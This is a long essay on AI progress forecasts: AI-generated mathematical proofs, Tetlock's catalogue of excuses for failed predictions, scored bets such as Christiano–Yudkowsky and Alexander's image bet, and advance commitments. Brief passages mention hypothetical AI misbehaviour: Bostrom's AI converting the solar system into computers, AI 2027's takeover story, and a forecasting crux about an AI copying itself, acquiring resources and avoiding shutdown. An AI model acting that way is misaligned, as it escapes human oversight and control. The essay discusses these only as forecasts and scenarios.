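Bastounis and colleagues don't say that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. So a skeptic who cites the mismatch as a reason to doubt the theorem goes too far, as does an enthusiast who says a computer has verified the 166-page paper. The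 enthusiast's mistake could mislead a mathematician who wants to borrow a step from the paper.

A stronger result may soon replace OpenAI's. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a blowup with no outside force. They left out a file of numerical data that one key step depends on, so by late November nobody outside the team could fully check the result.

### A proof before an explanation

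Many mathematicians accept the September theorem but say it has taught them little. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his research, said, "The paper is not written for humans". He said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the proof could help the field after serious rewriting. Twenty-five Fields medallists signed a statement complaining of "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians.

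In March 2026, six months before the announcement, Tao told Dwarkesh Patel that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to need a new kind of mathematics, or a new link between separate areas. Since he valued the ideas before the result arrived, the complaint does not seem to be a case of the AI effect, in which critics decide that proofs never mattered once machines can write them. It is a good reason to think that mathematics has gained less from the proof than the headlines suggest. It is a much weaker argument about what AI can do, because a proof that experts failed to find for decades is difficult to find whether or not anyone enjoys reading it.

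The next test was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. These points determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the hypothesis, and released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the prize problems by the end of the year.

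Lean can't check whether the formal statement in the code is the Riemann hypothesis, so people had to check that separately. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that two organizations that maintain Lean and its library certified both the statement and the proof on 21 November. Three days after that article, the same newspaper wrote that nobody beyond Alpöge's team had yet reported checking the statement, but the signed certificate is the better evidence.

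Alpöge chose the general approach but said Claude then "far outpaced" him, and he admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts it had worked out. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended Alpöge, although he tells his students that understanding is the goal. He wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Conrad and Calegari disagree about etiquette in mathematics, and neither was arguing that the theorem is false.

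Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long expected AI to become dangerously capable, went further, writing that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The best-known earlier example is in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), where an AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computers for the task. That story illustrates what a powerful system might do in pursuit of a harmless-looking goal, but it doesn't imply that any system able to find a proof must be that powerful. To show that people gave this warning in advance, Yudkowsky would need to cite an earlier statement that does make that claim.

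### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's largest release is also the hardest to judge. On 6 October, the company published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, on subjects from geometry to computer science. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results, and some offer only partial solutions, so it would be an overstatement to say that the model solved 722 problems.

Within a day OpenAI had withdrawn three of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one contained a sign error that ruined its argument, and the other two used a construction from it. OpenAI also revised fourteen more, to repair proofs or correct what the manuscripts claimed to prove. These seventeen are about 2.4% of the release. That is a poor estimate of how many manuscripts contain mistakes, because it counts only those OpenAI found and dealt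 with almost immediately.

OpenAI had warned that the results were at different stages of verification and that those without a Lean proof might contain errors. A representative said about half were published without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said the company should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. This is sensible advice, and its only drawback would have been a less impressive number of papers in the first announcement.

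Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, who works on Lean at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. His sample may be unrepresentative, and relevance is partly a matter of taste. His count is still more informative than most of the general reactions, because he had read the manuscripts and said how many.

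OpenAI presented the release as an effort to push the frontier of human knowledge. The Association for Human Mathematics called it "not a demonstration of science, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Neither statement helps a reader decide whether a particular proof is right.

Willison noted in August that OpenAI had not published figures on how many problems the model had attempted. OpenAI later published them. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* puts the number in the thousands, so most attempts failed or produced nothing that OpenAI chose to release.

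OpenAI was less open about a proof it announced on 26 October. It said a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical footing, which is half of another prize problem. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page written proof private while a committee of five physicists considered it. On 10 November, after checking that the Lean code matched the problem, the physicists said they were satisfied and published about a million lines of the code. They added that they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, which remained private, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

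Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official statement of that problem, called the result a very important milestone. The other half of the problem, known as the mass gap, requires proving that the theory predicts no massless particles. Witten guessed, "at the risk of possibly sounding foolish", that such a proof is "pretty far off".

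## Examine the excuses when a forecast date passes

Witten gave no date for the mass gap, so he can't miss one. Forecasters who do name a date often miss it, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent much of his career studying what they say afterward. A Long Now Foundation (2007) summary of one of his talks describes how he watched American political advisers explain away their failed predictions in the 1980s. Liberals had been sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives had been sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. Tetlock saw the same habit among experts on the Iraq War, who rarely said that their theory was wrong and instead said that events had almost gone their way, or that theirs had been the right mistake to make.

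### Tetlock's experts and their defences

In his 1999 paper *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, Tetlock followed experts who had made conditional forecasts ("if this happens, that will follow"). Those who had been at least 80% sure were right only about 45% of the time. He then looked at which defences the mistaken experts used and how well these preserved their confidence.

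Philip Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, covers roughly 28,000 forecasts by 284 experts over almost 20 years. According to Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. As a group, the experts barely beat random guessing, and they did about as well as educated people from other fields.

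LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* gives the book's list of seven defences. The table restates them in plain words, and the checks beside them are not Tetlock's.

| Defence | What would make it checkable |
|---|---|
| The conditions were not met, or the test was flawed | The forecaster stated the condition beforehand, and other people can see that it failed |
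| An outside shock intervened | Events return to the forecast path once the shock is over |
| It almost happened | A measured distance from the target, and the same allowance for opponents |
| Only the timing was off | A new date, with results to expect on the way |
| Nobody could have predicted it | Lower confidence in all the forecaster's similar predictions |
| It was the right mistake to make | An earlier statement that the forecaster was leaning to one side on purpose |
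| It was bad luck | A stated probability, and a long record to compare it with |

Any of these excuses can be true. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI gave a 60% chance that one of the company's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*, which marks the forecast false. About eight months after the deadline, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, which came from a different model. He could fairly say that he was close and only the timing was off. He could also point out that he had allowed a 40% chance of being wrong, but one miss can't show whether 60% was a sensible figure. A reader would need many of his 60% forecasts to check whether about six in ten came true.

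Tetlock also measured how much experts changed their minds. He divided them into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticize their own. After a wrong forecast, hedgehogs changed their beliefs only 19% as much as Bayes' rule required, while foxes changed theirs 59% as much. After a correct forecast, the figures were 80% for hedgehogs and 60% for foxes.

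Suppose the rule calls for an expert to lower her confidence by ten points after a miss and raise it by ten after a success. If she gets one forecast wrong and one right, she should end where she started. At Tetlock's rates, a hedgehog loses 1.9 points and gains 8, so she ends about 6 points more confident. A fox loses 5.9 and gains 6. A hedgehog who is right half the time would therefore grow steadily more certain.

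The experts who were right did not examine their success as critically as those who were wrong examined their failure. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, notes that experts commonly called their own misses near misses, but almost none asked for the same leniency towards an opponent. Few who correctly predicted that a government would survive asked how close it had come to falling. Tetlock tried giving partial credit for near misses and extra credit for bold predictions that came true. According to LeCompte, only implausibly large adjustments let the hedgehogs catch up with the foxes.

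### Amodei's 90% of code

Dario Amodei made a much-quoted forecast at a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reports that he expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He added that in 12 months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote nearly all of it, though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted.

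The 90% forecast was due between 10 June and 10 September 2025. The forecast for March 2026 contained the word "may", so hardly any outcome could have refuted it. He had not limited the claim to Anthropic, and Fortune understood him to mean all the code anyone produced.

In February 2026 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the 90% forecast had come true at Anthropic and for many people who used its models. He also called it a weak criterion, because writing 90% of the lines is very different from doing 90% of a software engineer's job. That distinction matches what he had said about programmers in March 2025. But he had not previously limited the forecast to Anthropic and many of its users. This limit is an example of the first defence in the table, because it changes which code counts.

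Nobody counts all the world's code, and there is no good evidence that AI wrote close to 90% of it by September 2025. The best company figure comes from Anthropic itself, which reported in June 2026 that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May, eight months after Amodei's window ended. (Merging code means accepting it into the shared version of a program.) A count that included discarded drafts and one-off scripts might be higher, so this figure doesn't necessarily conflict with Amodei's claim, though he should say what he was counting.

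Amodei's forecast failed on its original scope and dates. It was much better on direction, because Anthropic says AI's share of its code has risen from the low single digits before February 2025. A skeptic who thought in March 2025 that AI would never write most of a serious company's code has a bigger error to explain than Amodei does.

In the same interview, Amodei said that the technology had advanced roughly as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". A year or two is a small error in a forecast about a decade, but it is two to four times the six months he gave for the code, so he can't use the same margin to defend both forecasts.

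Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes it had been more precise and had included intermediate steps. Redwood therefore wrote a more exact version and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. If someone says after early 2027 that the forecast almost came true, readers can use Redwood's version to check how close it came.

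### The disappointment over GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of speculation, and many users thought it was a small improvement. The next day Sam Altman said that ChatGPT's new router, the software that chose which model should answer each question, had broken on launch day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

This is an outside-shock defence, and a good one for the first day. People could check it, because developers who called the model directly didn't use the router, and ordinary users should have seen better answers once OpenAI fixed the router. The defence can't explain why some people were still unimpressed by the model weeks later.

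Other supporters said users were making the wrong comparison. OpenAI had released o3 less than four months earlier, so GPT-5 looked like a small improvement, even though it was far ahead of GPT-4 from March 2023. Anyone could test this by giving the same problems to all three models. The explanation is a good reply to someone who said AI had not improved since GPT-4, but not to a user who expected a large improvement over o3 because enthusiasts had promised one.

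Supporters also argued that GPT-5 hadn't tested whether bigger models are better, since OpenAI had not made it much bigger. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, gives this some support in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The group thought GPT-5 was probably built on the same base model as GPT-4o. Its best guess, with what it called extremely wide uncertainty, was that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. OpenAI keeps such details secret, so outsiders can't confirm the explanation. A skeptic may also ask why OpenAI didn't train a much larger model if it expected size to bring large gains.

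### The grading of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project had its own forecasts to defend. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland and three others. It is a detailed story in which AI takes over coding at a fictional company early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year.

Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, but his median had moved to 2028 by publication. Critics who treat 2027 as the authors' firm prediction are therefore unfair, although the authors did choose the title. There is also reason to be careful with such stories, because Tetlock found that imagining a scenario makes people think it more likely, that extra detail strengthens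 the effect, and that foxes are more prone to it than hedgehogs.

Early in 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the story. Their overall estimate was about 65% of the predicted pace.

The individual forecasts varied in accuracy. The story predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, would rise 13 points, from 72% to 85%, by mid-2025, but it rose only 2.5 points, to 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than the story predicted for a leading company.

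They also had to correct an error in their published graph of how long a coding task, measured in human working time, AI could complete with 80% reliability. Real progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central path from their model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the incorrect line on the graph. They reported both figures, although they could have made an excuse by mentioning only the first.

The worst miss was on uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. AI Futures Project had started from too high an estimate for early 2025. A randomized trial by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, later found that experienced open-source programmers took longer when they could use AI tools from that period. AI Futures Project said the trial came out after the story, and that uplift in late 2025 was about what they had thought it was at the start of the year. One of the graders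 wrote on the blog Second Thoughts that the low score for uplift, 17%, came mostly from lowering the starting estimate, not from slow improvement afterwards.

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Across all 15 predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%, but 7 of them were about computing power. The authors averaged by category instead, so that computing power would not dominate, and got a less favorable 65%.

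They then used the error to calculate new dates. In the story, the rapid takeoff runs through 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, those intervals become about 32 and 51 months, which puts the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By then, Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

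In July 2026 the authors raised their estimate of the pace to "more like 75%". By the same simple arithmetic, the takeoff would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028, before any allowance for slower growth. They had moved their dates later during 2025 and were now moving them earlier. Forecasters who only want to keep a prediction from failing tend to keep postponing it.

"Only the timing was off" is usually an excuse because the people who say it give neither the size of the error nor a new deadline. *AI 2027* gave both a year before the main events of its story were due. It also gave figures for testing the next stage, such as $55 billion in annualized revenue for the leading company by 2026, and AI speeding up software research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of that year.

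A measured delay can still hide a deeper mistake. Dividing every date by 0.65 assumes that events are unfolding as forecast, only more slowly. But in 2025 revenue was ahead of the forecast while uplift was far behind, and uplift matters most to the story because it makes AI progress accelerate. If AI keeps earning more money without speeding up research very much, changing the dates won't correct the story.

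The authors also graded their own predictions and judged most of the qualitative ones to be on pace, though some of those are loose. For instance, they said the leading American company was 0 to 2 months ahead of its nearest rival, not 3 to 9 months as in the story. A reader objected in a comment that they hadn't named the leading company, so nobody else could check the estimate.

### Limits that AI passed

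Skeptics who predict a limit seldom give a date. In January 2022 Yann LeCun told Lex Fridman that an object on a table moves when you push the table, but that no text explains this. He said a model trained only on text would therefore never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". By the end of that year ChatGPT could correctly say what happens to the object.

"Never" is a risky forecast because one success refutes it. A defender could say the test was flawed because the example had become famous and the model might have memorized the answer. That is easy to check by changing the objects or adding a second table, and later models can usually answer these versions correctly. LeCun still doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence, and a question about a table can't settle that. But he had picked the example to illustrate what models could never learn from text, so when a model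 answered it correctly, he should have become less sure of the argument behind it.

The economist Bryan Caplan handled a similar miss much better. In January 2023 he gave ChatGPT one of his midterm exams and graded its answers a D. He bet that no AI would get As on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. In March GPT-4 got an A. Caplan suspected that it had seen the answers he had posted online, which was a reasonable excuse, and he tested it with a newer exam. GPT-4 got another A, and he said publicly that he would probably lose the bet, which still had almost six years to run.

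Some skeptical forecasts come true. Marcus predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage, and there is no sign that one did. The forecast was fairly safe, given how hard some of the tasks are, but he deserves credit for giving a number and a date. Elon Musk's forecast for the same year, that AI would probably be smarter than any single human, was bolder, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks it as mostly false.

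Groups of forecasters can also be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating AI progress. A skeptic who cites that panel's late date for AGI should also mention this result.

Forecasters had made the opposite mistake on some tests a year earlier. In a survey about 2025, they expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. In the same survey, they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

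Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that overshooting gives forecasters as a whole little reason to change their views, though some individuals should. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 generally predicted higher scores on FrontierMath than those who expected it later. But someone who thinks benchmarks measure little of what matters may expect high scores soon and human-level AI much later. They don't need to defend that combination if they stated it before the scores arrived.

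## State in advance what would change your mind

An advance commitment is a dated statement, made before a result, of what each possible outcome would mean. It is useful only if other people can apply it once the result is in. Chollet's 2024 condition was that nobody should have trained the model to anticipate the test, but he didn't specify how much training was too much, so readers later had to argue about whether 300 practice puzzles were too many. The writer should specify the outcome, the deadline, the test conditions, the judge and a probability, as well as how much success and failure would each change their belief.

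### A worked example

Suppose a mathematician thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will find most of the new proofs in her field by 2035. Epoch AI's list of 68 Erdős problems is a good test because it is public and nobody can add easy problems to it later. AI solved two of the 68 in the first run. At the end of 2026 she might write the following.

| Part | Her commitment |
|---|---|
| Outcome | One AI system solves at least 10 of the other 66 problems |
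| Deadline | 31 December 2027 |
| Conditions | Same budget as the first run, no hints from people |
| Judges | Two mathematicians named now, one of them chosen by an opponent |
| Probability | 25% |
| If it succeeds | Her belief rises from 30% to 72% |
| If it fails | Her belief falls from 30% to 16% |

The last three figures depend on her guesses that a success has a 60% chance if AI is on course to find most new proofs by 2035 and a 10% chance if it isn't. The overall chance of success is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25. By Bayes' rule, her probability that AI is on course becomes 0.18 ÷ 0.25 = 0.72 after a success and 0.12 ÷ 0.75 = 0.16 after a failure.

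She also lists the reasons she will accept for discounting a success. A problem won't count if somebody published a solution before the model's training ended, or if a person supplied a key step. If the laboratory spends up to ten times the budget, she will raise her 10% to 30%, and a success will take her only to 46%. She won't accept complaints that the proofs are ugly, that the company has something to sell, or that the problems were easy. She already has the problems, so she can say now which ones look easy. Burnham couldn't do that before the 2025 olympiad, because nobody outside the contest had seen the problems.

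An enthusiast who signs the same commitment should also give up some excuses, such as the claim that a better harness or the next model would have succeeded. Nine solutions would be nearly the same evidence as ten, so both sides should adjust their beliefs gradually, even if they use a cut-off to settle a bet.

### The Brier score

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how far a probability was from what happened:

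score = (probability given − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. People average the scores when there are several forecasts.

Forecasters get the best expected score, which is the lowest, by announcing the probability they believe. If someone believes the chance is p but announces q, their expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p. The mathematician's expected score is 0.1875 if she announces the 25% she believes, and 0.2275 if she says 5% to sound tougher.

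Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky both forecast whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad at some point from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the chance at 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

| Forecaster | Chance of gold | Score, given that it happened | Score if it had not |
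|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 8% | 0.846 | 0.006 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.706 | 0.026 |

Yudkowsky did better, but he also thought gold was unlikely, and both scored far worse than someone who had given it a 50% chance. One forecast is weak evidence of anyone's skill, though. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in those years. None did, and that forecast scored well, at 0.002.

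### What the olympiad forecast settled

Christiano and Yudkowsky had been arguing since November 2021 about how suddenly AI would advance, and an AI winning gold was one of the few near-term events to which they gave clearly different probabilities. They staked reputation, not money. Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit if an AI won gold, because Yudkowsky had given that result twice the probability Christiano had. If no AI won, Christiano would get about an eighth of a bit.

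He also said that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. He gave no figures for the opposite outcome, but they can be calculated from the ones he gave. If success had an 8% chance and would raise the first probability by 15 points, four years of failure should have lowered it by about 1.3 points.

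Christiano also said in advance how he would respond to partial success. A silver or bronze would not change his view, so he didn't need to revise it when AlphaProof scored 28 points in 2024. If an AI won gold in only some years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, his view would shift in the same direction, but by less. This happened in 2025, when both models solved five problems and missed the sixth.

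The wording was still ambiguous. Yudkowsky had spoken of the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", while Christiano meant an AI built before that summer's contest. A model finished in October 2025 would have met only the first description. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano called this the largest point of confusion and asked people to use his version, which he considered much more precise. After the July results, the difference did not matter. According to a reader's comment under his original post, the market resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed it.

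People had also expected a different kind of program to win. One commenter, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, warned in 2022 that specialized programs could work mechanically through geometry and certain equations, and that one might have scored 35 on the 2015 exam without being remotely able to solve problem 6. The 2025 models also scored 35 without solving problem 6, but by their makers' accounts they were language models writing ordinary proofs. That made their result more impressive than the one he feared, but the terms of the forecast counted both the same way.

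It is unclear whether the gold showed that Yudkowsky was right about sudden progress. Christiano had said in advance that forecasting the gold mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. After the result, a reader wrote, "I've lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

### Alexander's five pictures

Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a bet with more detailed terms, and it still ran into trouble. In June 2022 the image generator DALL-E 2 could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut when the prompt put it on the fox. It lacked compositionality, the ability to combine parts as a sentence describes. Alexander expected ordinary progress to fix this, while a commenter called Vitor thought a true solution would require something close to general intelligence.

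They bet $100 on five image prompts, and Alexander reprints the full terms in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. One prompt asked for a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven holding a key perches on a woman's shoulder. Another was for pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. On 1 June 2025 the best available model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct "in every particular". If they disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

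Three months later, Alexander published *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He wrote that Google's Imagen had succeeded on the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Imagen would not generate images of people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he counted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. He wrote in that 2022 post that the robots were not in the original bet. In 2025 he wrote that he and the other bettor had agreed on the substitution, but he did not say when.

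Surge AI, a company that pays people to grade AI output, showed the images to ten of its workers. Only the cat clearly passed. The workers split five to five on the llama, which was supposed to have a bell on its tail, and none of them thought the last robot looked like a farmer. (Surge gives the stake as $3,000, but it was $100 in the terms.) Alexander withdrew his claim, apologized to Vitor and added the error to his public list of mistakes, according to a newsletter entry copied on the wiki page *Edwin Chen*, named after Surge's founder. He corrected the error properly, but he could have avoided it by asking the agreed judge first.

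In January 2024 Surge AI graded again and passed DALL-E 3 on two prompts and Midjourney on none. Forecasters had expected better. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90%, for a Brier score of 0.81, and Alexander reports 62% on prediction markets, for a score of 0.38. The forecasters had to predict how strict the grader would be as well as how good the pictures would be.

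By December 2024 a reader had given Google's Imagen 3 four out of five in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*. Alexander gave apparently the same images three, because he saw no lipstick on the fox. Three was enough to win the bet, but he couldn't reach Surge's founder to confirm the result and decided to wait. On 1 June 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o got all five right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

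Alexander won the bet, but he had also made a bolder forecast. In *My Bet* (2022), he guessed that within a year or two OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3, much bigger but otherwise basically the same, that solved all these problems. DALL-E 3 came out on time but passed only two of the five prompts. GPT-4o passed all five, but it wasn't simply a bigger DALL-E 3. OpenAI says GPT-4o generates images by a different method, inside a language model. Alexander's win therefore doesn't show that size alone solved the problem.

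### Did the bet test compositionality?

Before Alexander withdrew his claim, Marcus objected in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?* (September 2022) that five prompts were far too few and that ten tries at each made the test too easy. He also complained that Alexander had run five models and celebrated the best, although Alexander's post gives results for only four.

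The objection about ten tries is strong, because a model that draws each scene correctly only one time in ten would probably have been good enough to win the bet. If the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and its chance of passing three or more of the five prompts is about 77%. Marcus preferred Winoground, a benchmark with 1,600 items, but its task is matching captions to existing pictures, so it wouldn't have tested drawing directly.

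Alexander accepted the point about sample size and said he had claimed only "some evidence". He was less careful in 2025, when he described the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality". The same post shows GPT-4o failing a harder prompt combining the fox, the raven, the basketball and a newspaper. Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, conceded that Alexander had a strong case on the specifics but denied that they settled the general question. Marcus was right on both points. GPT-4o's five first-try successes were still much stronger evidence than the minimum the bet required, and a skeptic who had said that such models could never put the lipstick on the fox was wrong.

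### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus has his own wager with Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The two set out the terms and listed the tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024. If AI can do at least eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

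Those odds would normally make sense for Brundage only if he thought his chance of winning was above 20 ÷ 22, or 91%. Readers can infer almost nothing from them about what Marcus believes, according to an update to the post. Both men have also promised to donate their sums whatever happens, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. At one point the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning.

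The list is less balanced than it looks, because Brundage can miss only two of the ten tasks and so needs at least one of the three that call for work of Pulitzer, Oscar or Nobel calibre. He would lose the bet even if an AI did the other seven, which range from understanding new novels to writing sound legal briefs. Yet both men agreed only that eight out of ten would be strong evidence of general ability, not that seven would be evidence against it.

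The two men will agree on a panel of judges, who have broad discretion. The judges must decide whether each task is feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has done it. They may allow some tailoring to a task, but not ten separate systems. Their discretion prevents some silly outcomes, but it also gives the losing side plenty of room to dispute the result.

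Marcus and Brundage have already had to clarify the mathematics task, in which an AI must turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, they narrowed it to proofs that rely on results already in formal libraries, or within reach of them, and required success on 20 papers out of 20. The Navier–Stokes dispute suggests that the judges may also have to decide whether an AI that produces a valid formal proof different from the published one has converted the proof or replaced it.

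The wager is still open. The deadline is the end of 2027, and the judges may then take months to decide.

### The case against strict commitments

People can bet only on things they can specify, and AI tends to be better at those. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten forecasts that its author made in January, five given about an 80% chance and five about 20%. By mid-August, AI's progress in mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts. AI systems had reportedly earned perfect scores at the olympiad, but the author could find no documented case of an AI organizing a child's birthday party from start to finish. The author notes having chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them disproportionately easy for AI.

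An older bet shows the same pattern. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against fast progress on a list of milestones. The list included benchmark scores, a mathematics olympiad gold medal, and two milestones in the physical world: a robot that unloads a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. About three years later, a reader noted that AI had passed the benchmark and mathematics milestones but neither of the physical ones.

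A strict commitment can also keep people arguing about the terms when they should be asking what the test missed. Surge's graders spent time on whether a basketball was red or orange, which has little to do with whether a model can combine the parts of a sentence. Edwin Chen asked how well the bet measured image understanding in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*. Barnett did learn from his test. Within a year he had reexamined the milestones, decided several were weak, and conceded before he had lost. He said even a win would probably have come from a technicality.

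These are good reasons to write a commitment carefully and to keep its result separate from the wider question, but not to avoid commitments, because someone who makes none can hide a change of mind much more easily. One of the 2026 forecasts gave a 20% chance that an AI would write a publishable paper in a top mathematics or computer science venue. By August, AI had found the results for such a paper, but critics doubted that it could explain them well enough. The forecaster handled this well, calling the case ambiguous but "beaten in spirit", even though counting it as a success would worsen the Brier score for that forecast from 0.04 to 0.64.

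People who grade past predictions can also state in advance what would change their verdicts. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an influential 2024 essay on AI progress and states what evidence would reverse each grade, so readers can hold the grader, as well as the essay, to a standard.

### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and agree beforehand on what the results would mean. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the practice as an alternative to trading hostile papers. Unlike in an ordinary challenge, neither side can easily complain afterwards that the other chose the test.

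The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with AI risk in 2023 and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The 11 participants who were concerned about AI, all experts in the field, gave a median 20% chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. The 11 skeptics, mostly superforecasters, gave a median of 0.12%. Together, the two groups looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100.

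Neither group moved much towards the other during the project. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them, or one percentage point out of roughly 20. They were a small group, selected for their disagreement and forecasting their own reactions, so the figure may be too low or too high. But it suggests that even a well-designed test in the next few years would leave most of this dispute unresolved.

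The groups were much closer when asked about a broader set of outcomes over a longer period. The skeptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years.
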